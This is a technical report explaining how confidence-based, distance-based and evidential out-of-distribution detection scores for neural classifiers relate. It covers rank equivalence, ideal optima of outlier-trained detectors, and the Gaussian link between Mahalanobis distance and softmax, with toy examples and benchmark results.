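# How distance-based, confidence-based and evidential out-of-distribution scores are related

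## Three families of out-of-distribution scores

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. A detector gives each input a numerical score that is higher the more the input resembles the training data. The system accepts inputs that score above a threshold and can refuse to answer or call for a human when an input scores below it.

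Classifiers need out-of-distribution (OOD) detection because a network with ten output classes assigns every input to one of the ten, even if it belongs to none of them. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, give the example of a kangaroo on the road. Training sets for self-driving cars consist mostly of common urban objects such as cars and pedestrians, so the kangaroo may not fit any of the software's classes. Li and colleagues call the arrival of new categories semantic shift. They distinguish it from covariate shift, where the categories stay the same and only the look of the inputs changes, for instance through weather or lighting. OOD detection mostly concerns semantic shift.

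*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name of the task to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel were worried about silent failure, such as a diagnostic model that keeps returning confident answers on cases it should pass to a doctor. When they fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%.

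### From an input to a probability

A deep classifier turns an input into class probabilities in stages. Its hidden layers compute long lists of numbers, and the activations of the last hidden layer form the feature vector h. In a ResNet-50, a standard image network, h has 2,048 entries. A final linear layer then computes one logit for each class k,

z_k = w_k·h + b_k,

where w_k is the weight vector of the class and b_k its bias. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, so that they sum to one:

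p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

A classifier loses information between its features and its output probabilities. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has 1,000 classes in its usual form, so the last layer of a ResNet-50 maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000, and many different feature vectors have identical logits. The softmax then discards the overall level of the logits, since adding 5 to every logit multiplies each exponential by e⁵, which cancels. The information available to a detector therefore depends on whether it reads the features, the logits or the probabilities. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) sorts detectors partly on this basis, into logit-based and feature-based ones, and Li and colleagues use the same two headings among others. Detectors that read the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution form a third family in this report.

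### Confidence

The oldest of the scores is the confidence itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP),

MSP = max_k p_k,

which looks odd next to their own noise experiment. Their justification was an observation. Taken as a probability of being right, softmax confidence is far too high on strange inputs, and they blamed the exponential, which turns small additions to a logit into large shifts of probability. But confidence on familiar inputs is usually higher still, and a detector only needs the gap. In the noise experiment a real digit outscored a noise image about 90% of the time, despite that 91% average. Five years later *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still described the MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat.

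Trouble comes with many similar classes. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives two lookalike breeds a logit of 12 each and the other 998 classes a logit of 0. The MSP is just under 0.5, which looks like doubt about whether the picture belongs at all, when the only doubt is about the breed. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, made this argument and proposed skipping the softmax:

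maximum logit = max_k z_k.

The dog photograph now scores 12, whether one breed or two reach that value. For a classifier trained on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, the average AUROC (a measure of separation, defined below, on which 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect) rose from 76.0% with the MSP to 85.8% with the new score. On ImageNet it rose from 85.2% to 87.2%, though against one kind of random noise it fell from 89% to 79%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten fairly distinct classes, the two scores had AUROCs of 90.08% and 90.22%, which fits the explanation.

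Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used all the logits at once:

negative energy = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

This is a smoothed maximum. It is never below the largest logit and never exceeds it by more than log K. The name comes from energy-based models, which assign low energy to likely data and high energy to unlikely data. Liu and colleagues argued that ordinary classifier training lowers the energy of training inputs, and that the score therefore follows the density of the data. That is an interpretation of a network nobody trained to model density. Their second argument needs no such reading. Taking the logarithm of the MSP gives

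log MSP = maximum logit − negative energy.

Both terms on the right tend to be high for ID inputs, so the subtraction removes part of the signal useful for detection. As an illustration, they compared one hand-picked pair of images, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

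### Distance

A detector can also stop one stage earlier and ask where the feature vector lies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which pools the spread of features around their class means. The score is

Mahalanobis score = max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

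the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The inverse covariance rescales the space, so that a deviation counts for little in a direction where training features vary a lot and for much in a direction where they hardly vary.

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this to work. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share a covariance, the resulting class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax over linear logits. The converse need not hold, but they reasoned that a trained softmax network might already have features with roughly this distribution. They found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean classified about as accurately as the softmax did. They criticized the MSP for relying on a "label-overfitted" output space, in which an abnormal input gets high confidence because it is far from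 the decision boundary.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, the MSP accepted about 68% of the SVHN images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The Mahalanobis score as written above accepted about 45%. The headline figure of under 4% comes from a fuller version that also slightly perturbs each input to raise its score and combines distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. Distance alone therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement over the MSP.

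The Gaussian assumption drew an objection from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They ran a statistical test for normality on the features of each class, and the test rejected it at the 0.05 level. Their detector assumes no shape at all. It rescales every feature vector to length one, v = h/‖h‖, and measures how far the test input lies from its k-th nearest training example:

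nearest-neighbour score = −‖v − v_(k)‖.

Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The rescaling matters because they report that nearest-neighbour distance on a standard classifier's features performed poorly without it. On a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, and again with 95% of ID images accepted, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29% of OOD images on average over five datasets, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis score and 58% for the MSP.

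### Evidence

A third approach changes what the network outputs. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over vectors of class probabilities, with one positive parameter α_k for each class. The sum of the parameters,

S = α_1 + … + α_K,

is the Dirichlet strength. The average class probabilities are α_k/S, and the larger S is, the more tightly the distribution gathers around that average. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, treated the parameters as a tally of support. Their network produces a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class, they set α_k = e_k + 1, and they define the uncertainty as K/S.

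With no evidence, every parameter is 1, S equals K and the uncertainty is 1. Every vector of class probabilities is then equally likely, which Sensoy and colleagues describe as "I do not know". In their example with ten classes, the first class has 40 units of evidence and the others have none. The strength is 50, the uncertainty is 10/50 = 0.2, and the average probability of the first class is 41/50 = 0.82. They also rotated a handwritten 1 in steps. An ordinary softmax network classified it as a 2 and later as a 5, with high probability each time, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose once the rotation passed about 50 degrees.

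*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) uses a distribution over class probabilities because flat probabilities have two different causes. The input may come from a familiar region where classes overlap, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A two-class Dirichlet with parameters (100, 100) and one with parameters (1, 1) both average to fifty-fifty, but their strengths S are 200 and 2. A detector can therefore tell them apart using S but not using the average.

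If α_k = exp(z_k), the average of the Dirichlet is the softmax, so any ordinary classifier can be treated as a Dirichlet model. But multiplying all the parameters by a hundred makes the strength a hundred times larger without changing the average. As Malinin and Gales point out, standard cross-entropy training depends only on the average, so it leaves the strength undetermined. This is why evidential networks have their own training objectives.

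### Grading a detector

Two measures are the most common in the literature. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. If three ID inputs score 5, 4 and 2 and two OOD inputs score 3 and 1, the ID input scores higher in five of the six pairings and the AUROC is 83%.

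FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass; lower is better. Sun and colleagues stress that this threshold depends only on ID data, which is convenient because no one can collect a sample covering every kind of OOD input. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, interpret FPR95 as the probability that an OOD input is mistaken for an ID input at that threshold.

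One score can be better than another on FPR95 but worse on AUROC. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network against SVHN, replacing the MSP with negative energy improved the FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but lowered the AUROC from 91.89% to 90.96%. Energy separated the inputs better around the 95% threshold but slightly worse across the whole range of thresholds, so a claim that one score beats another needs to include the measure used.

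Results also depend heavily on which data are used as OOD. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs have little in common with them. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed this difference early, using a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. The MSP reached an AUROC of 80% against tweets but 61% against weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper text. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between image datasets and found that detection tended to get worse as that distance shrank.

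Current benchmarks label whole datasets as near or far. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues follow the OpenOOD benchmark and count CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as near. The far sets include house numbers, handwritten digits and textures. These labels are only a rough guide to how hard a dataset is to detect. When Yang and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier called Swin-B, negative energy reached an AUROC of 95.2% on iNaturalist, a far set of plant and animal photographs. On Places, another far set, its AUROC was 77.0%, lower than on any of the three near sets.

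### Four points in a plane

A toy classifier shows how differently the scores can behave. It has two-dimensional feature vectors and two classes, with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The shared covariance is the identity matrix, so Mahalanobis distance equals Euclidean distance. The weight vectors equal the class means and both biases are −2, so a feature vector (x, y) has logits 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, which don't depend on y.

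Point A = (2, 0) is on a class mean. B = (6, 0) is in the same direction from the origin but three times as far away. C = (2, 4) is off the line through A and B, and D = (0, 0) is halfway between the classes.

| Point | Logits | Maximum logit | MSP | Negative energy | Squared distance to nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | 2, −6 | 2 | 0.9997 | 2.00 | 0 |
| B = (6, 0) | 10, −14 | 10 | almost 1 | 10.00 | 16 |
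| C = (2, 4) | 2, −6 | 2 | 0.9997 | 2.00 | 16 |
| D = (0, 0) | −2, −2 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.31 | 4 |

Confidence and distance both rank A above D, but they disagree about B and C. All three confidence scores rank B first, A and C tied for second, and D last. Distance ranks A first, D second, and B and C tied for last.

Applying thresholds makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the training features come in equal numbers from two Gaussians with these means and this covariance. To accept 95% of them, a maximum-logit detector needs a threshold of about −1.15, and a distance detector needs a limit of about 5.6 on the squared distance. The maximum-logit detector then accepts A, B and C and rejects D, while the distance detector accepts A and D and rejects B and C. The MSP and negative energy lead to the same decisions as the maximum logit here, so the confidence scores and the distance score agree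 only on A.

The nearest-neighbour score has no column because it needs an actual training set, but its rescaling step would already make A and B indistinguishable by moving both to (1, 0). D has length zero, so it has no direction to keep. The Dirichlet strength has no column either, because it depends on how outputs become parameters. The simplest rule of Sensoy and colleagues takes each positive output as evidence and counts negative ones as zero. It would give these logits strengths of 4, 12, 4 and 2, which is the same order as the confidence scores.

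We can't tell from the toy example which detector is right about B, C or D, because that depends on where OOD inputs land, and real ones land in more than one kind of place. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues, negative energy and the Mahalanobis score had almost the same average FPR95 on the same network, 38.02% and 37.94%, but they did well on different datasets. Negative energy wrongly accepted 54% of the house-number images, compared with 9% for the Mahalanobis score. On cropped LSUN scenes, it wrongly accepted 10%, compared with 68% for the Mahalanobis score.

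Changing the network can reverse the ranking too. Yang and colleagues compared detectors on ImageNet classifiers, with about 1% of the training images available for fitting means and covariances. Negative energy had a higher average AUROC than the Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-50 (82.0% versus 63.6%) but a lower one on Swin-B (84.0% versus 87.9%).

Both scores are computed from the same feature vector, and Lee and colleagues, in their argument for the Mahalanobis score, derive the softmax from the same Gaussians. When do the families agree, and why do they sometimes disagree?

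## When two scores count as the same

Two scores can have different scales and still lead to the same decisions. For example, the MSP lies between 0 and 1 and its logarithm is never positive, but accepting inputs with an MSP above 0.9 is the same as accepting inputs with a log MSP above about −0.105. Two scores should therefore count as the same if they rank inputs in the same order, whatever their values.

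### One ranking on many scales

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, called two scores f and g equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every possible pair of an ID and an OOD distribution. They proved that this holds exactly when there is a strictly increasing function φ with

f(x) = φ(g(x)) for every input x.

This relation is called rank equivalence. Half of the proof is that the AUROC depends only on which of two inputs scores higher and whether they tie, and a strictly increasing function preserves both.

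For the other half, suppose the ID distribution always produces the input x and the OOD distribution always produces y. The AUROC of f is then 1 if f(x) is larger than f(y), 0.5 if they are equal, and 0 if f(x) is smaller. Since g has the same AUROC as f for every choice of x and y, it orders any two inputs as f does. We can therefore define φ by φ(g(x)) = f(x) for every input x. This is well defined because inputs that tie under g also tie under f.

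If a threshold τ on g accepts 95% of ID inputs, the threshold φ(τ) on f accepts the same inputs, both ID and OOD, so the two scores have equal FPR95. *What Remains OOD?* (2026), which studies models that match images with text concepts, proves that a strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves every decision unchanged if the threshold is recalibrated on the transformed score.

The word "strictly" matters because a function that is flat in places can create ties. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) points out that these ties can change the AUROC. Rounding is one such function. With two classes and a gap of 20 between the logits, the MSP is about 1 − 2×10⁻⁹, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. A gap of 24 also gives exactly 1, so the computed MSP cannot rank the two inputs, although the exact MSP could.

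The function must also be the same for every input. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) examines this for the evidential uncertainty K/S. Adding ten classes without evidence to a ten-class model raises an uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.33 and one of 0.5 to 0.67. This changes every value but not the order, so the AUROC stays the same. Now suppose the original ten-class model gives an ID input a strength S of 40 and an OOD input a strength of 50. Their uncertainties are 0.25 and 0.2, so the OOD input is wrongly ranked as less uncertain. Doubling K in the numerator for the OOD input alone raises its uncertainty to 0.4 and reverses the ranking, even though the network hasn't changed.

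In the toy classifier from the previous section, the maximum logit is 2|x| − 2 and the MSP is 1/(1 + exp(−4|x|)). Both increase strictly with |x|, as does the negative energy, so the three scores are rank-equivalent. The distance score also depends on y, so no function of |x| can reproduce it.

With more classes, the three confidence scores can rank inputs differently. For example, in a ten-class problem, one input might have two logits of 5 and eight of 0, and another might have one logit of 5.5 and nine of 0. The maximum logit ranks the second input higher, 5.5 to 5, while negative energy ranks the first higher, 5.72 to 5.54, so the two scores are not rank-equivalent. Benchmark results can't prove that two scores are rank-equivalent, because the definition covers all distributions and a benchmark samples only a few.

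### Four weaker relations

Scores can be related without being rank equivalent, and it is easy to mistake one relation for another.

Two scores may be equal under a modelling assumption. For example, Lee and colleagues derive the softmax from Gaussian features. The algebra is exact, but it applies to a given network only if the network's features are Gaussian.

Two training methods may also have scores that are rank-equivalent at the ideal optimum, meaning they would rank all inputs identically if both networks reached the lowest possible expected loss. Real networks are trained on finite data for a finite time, so they are not guaranteed to come close to that loss.

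A correlation on a sample is a statement about particular inputs. In a ten-class model, negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most log 10, or about 2.3. If the maximum logit varies much more than that over a test set, the two scores must correlate strongly, even though they are not rank equivalent. (A later section covers groups of real detectors whose scores are correlated.)

The weakest relation between two scores is a tie on a benchmark, because tied scores can still make different errors. Take two ID inputs, a and b, and two OOD inputs, c and d. One detector ranks them a, c, b, d from highest to lowest, and another ranks them b, d, a, c. Each ranks the ID input higher in three of the four ID–OOD pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. The first misorders b and c, and the second misorders a and d. At the strictest threshold that accepts both ID inputs, the first detector also accepts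 c and rejects d, while the second accepts d and rejects c.

*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a formula for the change in AUROC when one score replaces another. The change equals the share of ID–OOD pairs that only the new score ranks correctly, minus the share that only the old score ranks correctly, plus half the change in the share of ties. Switching from the first detector to the second fixes the ranking of one pair in four and breaks it for another one in four, so AUROC stays the same. The same kind of cancellation produced the near-identical averages of negative energy and the Mahalanobis score in the experiments of Sun and colleagues.

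Full rank equivalence means only that two scores put inputs in the same order. Squaring the MSP leaves every ranking unchanged but turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.81, so at most one of the two values can correctly estimate the probability that the prediction is right.

### Learning from example outliers

Detectors trained with example outliers are a good test for these distinctions, because several groups proposed quite different training methods for the same kind of data. Photographs of things outside the training classes are easy to find. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers to give uniform class probabilities on such images. For CIFAR-10 this cut the average FPR95 of the MSP from 34.9% to 9.5%, on test sets separate from the training outliers. (They counted OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is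 the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Rank-equivalent scores agree on this version too.)

*An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues, 2021) gives outliers their own class, K + 1, and uses its probability as the OOD signal. Earlier researchers had doubted this would work, since a single class might only capture inputs aligned with its weight vector. Liu and colleagues trained on the energy itself. The simplest approach is a binary discriminator, a network with one output that estimates whether an input is ID or an outlier.

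What would each method compute if training went perfectly? Bitterwolf and colleagues answered this with two quantities. The first is

q = p(ID | x),

the probability that an input x came from the ID data and not from the training outliers. The second is the set of class probabilities p(k | x, ID), which an ideal ordinary classifier would output. Write m for the largest of them.

**Binary discriminator.** If the network outputs q̂ for an input, its expected loss there is −q log q̂ − (1 − q) log(1 − q̂). Setting the derivative to zero gives q̂ = q. By Bayes' rule,

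q = r / (r + λ), where r = p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD),

and λ is the ratio of outliers to ID inputs in training. Since q increases strictly with r for any λ, q is rank equivalent to the likelihood ratio r. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) recalls why r is the right target: by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. This optimality holds only for the OOD distribution in the denominator. An ideal discriminator is the best possible detector for the outliers it trained on, and other outliers have other ratios.

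**Background class.** An ideal network with a background class outputs q · p(k | x, ID) for each ordinary class k and 1 − q for the background class. One natural score is one minus the background probability, which is q again. The other is the largest ordinary class probability, q · m, which is high only if the input looks ID and clearly belongs to one class.

**Outlier exposure.** The training loss is the usual cross-entropy on ID inputs plus, on outliers, the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. At a given input the two parts combine into one cross-entropy whose target for class k is

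q · p(k | x, ID) + (1 − q) / K.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target. The MSP of an ideal network is therefore

q · m + (1 − q) / K = q · (m − 1/K) + 1/K.

**Energy with margins.** Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the usual classification loss. It is the squared excess of an ID input's energy over a margin m_in, and the squared shortfall of an outlier's energy below a higher margin m_out. (Evidential training has a close counterpart, derived in a later section.) Between the margins, the expected penalty at an input is

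q · (E − m_in)² + (1 − q) · (m_out − E)².

The ideal energy is a weighted average of the margins, E = q · m_in + (1 − q) · m_out. Negative energy then increases linearly with q and is rank equivalent to the binary discriminator. Both parts of the loss can reach their optimum together because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

Outlier exposure uses the logits differently. For an outlier, the gradient of its loss with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K. These gradients sum to zero, so a step taken directly on the logits leaves their average unchanged and reduces the differences between them. *AOE* (2026) proves this contraction and calls it over-softening. Energy training instead shifts the overall level of the logits. The two methods therefore have different ideal scores, even though both fine-tune a trained classifier on outliers. The energy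 method matches a binary discriminator that needs no classes.

### Density and uniform noise

The same algebra covers a much older idea, which is to estimate the probability density of the training data and reject inputs where it is low. Suppose the training outliers are uniform noise, with every pixel drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Their density is 1 everywhere, so the ideal discriminator outputs

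q = p(x | ID) / (p(x | ID) + λ).

This increases strictly with p(x | ID). A perfect density estimate is therefore rank equivalent to a perfect discriminator between the training data and noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues give this as a reason why density scores have done badly on images. Telling photographs of cats and trucks from television static is easy, and learning to do it does little to teach a network that a house number is neither a cat nor a truck. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem when they used noise-distorted images as training outliers. The classifier soon memorized the noise pattern and was no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input.

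Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10. They compared two density models, PixelCNN++ and a variational autoencoder, with a discriminator trained against uniform noise. All three separated CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. Elsewhere the results were poor, and they didn't match:

| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | Classrooms (LSUN) | Mean of seven sets without uniform noise |
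|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ density | 7.1% | 89.0% | 57.1% |
| Autoencoder density | 21.0% | 83.0% | 58.0% |
| Discriminator against noise | 71.2% | 34.7% | 45.9% |

An AUROC of 7.1% is far worse than guessing, and means that PixelCNN++ gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images in about 93% of pairs. The three scores would rank every image identically at their ideal optimum, but here they disagree about as much as they can. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the disagreement to chance. Uniform noise almost never looks like a photograph, so training hardly constrains the models' scores on photographs outside CIFAR-10.

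### Similar formulas that rank differently

For detectors trained on real photographs, the ideal scores reduce to three formulas: q, q · m, and q · (m − 1/K) + 1/K. The last two are not rank equivalent, although they look nearly the same. Suppose there are ten classes. Input P very probably comes from the ID data (q = 0.9), but its class is unclear (m = 0.5). Input Q is less likely to be ID (q = 0.56), but if it is, its class is fairly clear (m = 0.8). The second formula ranks P slightly higher, at 0.450 against 0.448, while the third ranks Q higher, at 0.492 against 0.460. For the energy method, the margins in this example are −23 and −5.

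| Score at the ideal optimum | Input P | Input Q | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary discriminator, or one minus the background probability | 0.900 | 0.560 | P |
| Negative energy after margin training | 21.2 | 15.1 | P |
| Largest ordinary class probability with a background class | 0.450 | 0.448 | P |
| MSP after outlier exposure | 0.460 | 0.492 | Q |

The theorem implies that this one reversal is enough to construct distributions on which the two scores give opposite results. If all ID inputs were like P and all outliers like Q, the background-class maximum would have an AUROC of 1 and outlier exposure an AUROC of 0.

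The order reverses because subtracting 1/K gives the classifier more influence. Without the subtraction, Q's class probability is 1.6 times P's (0.8/0.5). With it, the ratio rises to 1.75 (0.7/0.4), which exceeds P's advantage in q of about 1.61 (0.9/0.56). The effect fades as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes and the same q and m, outlier exposure gives P 0.4501 and Q 0.4484, so both formulas again score P higher.

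Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case where the subtraction gives an outlier the same score as an in-distribution input. A classifier sorts photographs of one-euro coins by which of K countries issued them, but only one side of the coin differs between countries. An ideal classifier gives every country a probability of 1/K when shown the common side. If the training outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to output the same probabilities for them. The coin and the chip then get exactly the same score, and more data or longer training wouldn't help. A binary discriminator separates them easily, as does the background-class maximum, which is about 1/K for the coin and about 0 for the chip.

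The score q is optimal when the OOD inputs encountered in use come from the same distribution as the training outliers, but they usually don't. The factor m adds information that depends less on the choice of training outliers.

### What trained networks do

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using OpenImages, a set of about nine million photographs, as the training outliers. They kept the architecture and data augmentation the same and trained most methods on the same schedule, but energy training fine-tuned an already trained classifier for ten epochs. They also built a "shared" network in which a binary discriminator and an ordinary classifier have common hidden layers but separate outputs, so that q and m can be read off and combined by any of the formulas. The table gives the mean FPR95 over seven OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, this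 time with ID inputs as the positive class.

| Method | Ideal score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | – | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Energy with margins | q | 18.6% | 35.9% |
| Background class, background probability | q | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Shared network, discriminator only | q | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| Background class, largest ordinary probability | q · m | 16.5% | 33.3% |
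| Shared network, product | q · m | 16.0% | 33.0% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | q · (m − 1/K) + 1/K | 15.2% | 35.0% |

The ordinary classifier differs much more from the methods trained with outliers than those methods differ from each other. On CIFAR-10, the methods group as expected from the theory: those with ideal score q lie between 18.6% and 19.6%, and those that include the class probabilities lie between 15.2% and 16.5%. On CIFAR-100, the order mostly reverses, and energy training doesn't match the other two methods with ideal score q. The difference in training schedule may be part of the reason. The energy model also had lower classification accuracy, 73.5% against 77.2% for the ordinary classifier.

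Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the differences among these methods as minor. Averaged over five combinations of training data and outliers, the background-class scores, outlier exposure and the shared discriminator and its combinations all fall between 18.4% and 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary classifier. But the results differ much more on individual test sets. The cleanest comparison changes only the score on a single network, the CIFAR-10 network with a background class. With q, it accepted 2.4% of house numbers and 72.0% of CIFAR-100 images. With q · m, it accepted 7.5% and 55.2%. So q is better on the far set (house numbers) and q · m is better on the near set (CIFAR-100), and these differences mostly cancel in the average.

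These differences are also larger than the variation between training runs. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, the background-class network averaged 19.2% with q and 16.0% with q · m, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100 the averages were 31.1% and 35.5%, though the q · m result varied by about two points between runs.

The choice of outliers matters more than the choice of formula. When Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which the CIFAR images originally came, the CIFAR-10 background-class network reached 7.5% with q and 7.4% with q · m. The share of CIFAR-100 images accepted with q fell from 72.0% to 24.8%. They also used a simpler augmentation in these runs, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop. (The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures.) With outliers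 this close to the ID data in origin and style, multiplying q by m adds very little.

Using house numbers as the training outliers had the opposite effect. The discriminator in the shared CIFAR-10 network then detected house numbers perfectly, but its mean AUROC on other OOD data was only 58.5%. Multiplying its output by the largest class probability raised this to 90.2%. FPR95 fell from 73.0% to 46.3% for the shared network but rose from 54.3% to 63.0% for the network with a background class.

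This helps explain some conflicting claims in the earlier papers. Liu and colleagues reported an average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 3.3% for energy training and 8.5% for outlier exposure. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both groups' published models on their own seven sets, energy training had 9.0% and outlier exposure 8.3%. About three-quarters of outlier exposure's 0.7-point lead comes from CIFAR-100 images, a near-OOD set that Liu and colleagues hadn't included. Similarly, Thulasidasan and colleagues reported a large lead for the background class over outlier exposure, for instance 0.2% versus 17.3% on photographs of places, but they had taken the second figure from the earlier paper. The lead disappeared when both methods were trained under the same conditions and tested on different sets. Much of the apparent superiority of some scores was probably due to differences in training or in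 the choice of test data.

Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that their equivalences hold for ideal optima, that training may approach those optima infinitely slowly, and that each method may have its own biases along the way. For example, a discriminator has the same ideal output whether it trains alone or together with a classifier, yet in their CIFAR-10 experiments its mean FPR95 was 23.5% alone and 19.6% with shared layers. The classifier improved even more, with the mean FPR95 of its MSP score falling from 53.0% to 29.3%, though the classifier's own loss never involved an outlier. On CIFAR-100 the same figure barely changed, from 67.6% to 67.2%.

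An ordinary classifier's loss never includes OOD inputs, so even minimizing it perfectly doesn't determine the scores on them. Any argument that the classifier's confidence agrees with a distance must therefore assume something about its features, usually that they are Gaussian.

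## Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence under one Gaussian model

Lee and colleagues drew a link between Gaussian features and the softmax. If the features of each class k are Gaussian with mean μ_k and a shared covariance matrix Σ, and all K classes are equally common, then the Mahalanobis distances determine the class probabilities. However, one term of the distance cancels when these probabilities are computed, so the Mahalanobis score and the confidence scores can rank inputs differently.

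### From distances to logits

Write D_k for the squared Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector h to the mean of class k. Multiplying it out gives three terms:

D_k = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k.

The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class. Call it Q. It is the squared Mahalanobis length of h, meaning its squared distance from the origin. The next term is linear in h, and the last is a constant for each class. Multiplying everything by −½ gives

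−½D_k = z_k − ½Q, where z_k = w_k·h + b_k, w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k and b_k = −½μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k is its density at h divided by the sum of all the class densities. A Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−½D_k), and the proportionality factor depends only on Σ, so it cancels:

p_k = exp(−½D_k) / (exp(−½D_1) + … + exp(−½D_K)).

Replacing each −½D_k with z_k − ½Q gives every term in the numerator and denominator a factor of exp(−½Q). This factor also cancels, leaving the softmax of z_1, …, z_K. Lee and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix. They also cover classes of unequal frequency by adding the logarithm of each class's frequency to its bias.

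The shared covariance is essential. If each class had its own matrix Σ_k, the term hᵀΣ_k⁻¹h would differ between classes and would not cancel, so the logits would be quadratic in h. The derivation also requires a particular set of weights, Σ⁻¹μ_k. (A later section examines whether trained networks have them.)

Taking the best class on both sides gives the exact relation between the two scores:

Mahalanobis score = 2 × maximum logit − Q.

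Q has no effect on scores that depend only on differences between distances. *MahaVar* (2026) proposes using the variance of an input's Mahalanobis distances across the classes. For squared distances, Q adds the same amount to each one, so it does not change the variance, which is four times the variance of the logits. The toy points A = (2, 0) and C = (2, 4) therefore have the same variance. A has squared distances of 0 and 16 to the two means, and C has 16 and 32, so the gap is 16 for both.

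### Energy is log density plus a length

The density of the features, over all classes together, is the average of the K Gaussian densities. Taking its logarithm and substituting the logits gives

negative energy = log p(h) + ½Q + constant.

In the toy classifier, Σ is the identity matrix, so Q is simply x² + y², and the constant is log 4π, or about 2.53. The formula reproduces all four energies:

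| Point | Log density + 2.53 | ½Q | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | 0.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| B = (6, 0) | −8.00 | 18 | 10.00 |
| C = (2, 4) | −8.00 | 10 | 2.00 |
| D = (0, 0) | −1.31 | 0 | −1.31 |

B and C have the same density, about 1/3,000 of A's. C's log density is 8 lower than A's and its ½Q is 8 higher, so C and A have the same energy. B's log density is also 8 lower, but its ½Q is 16 higher, so B scores 8 higher than A.

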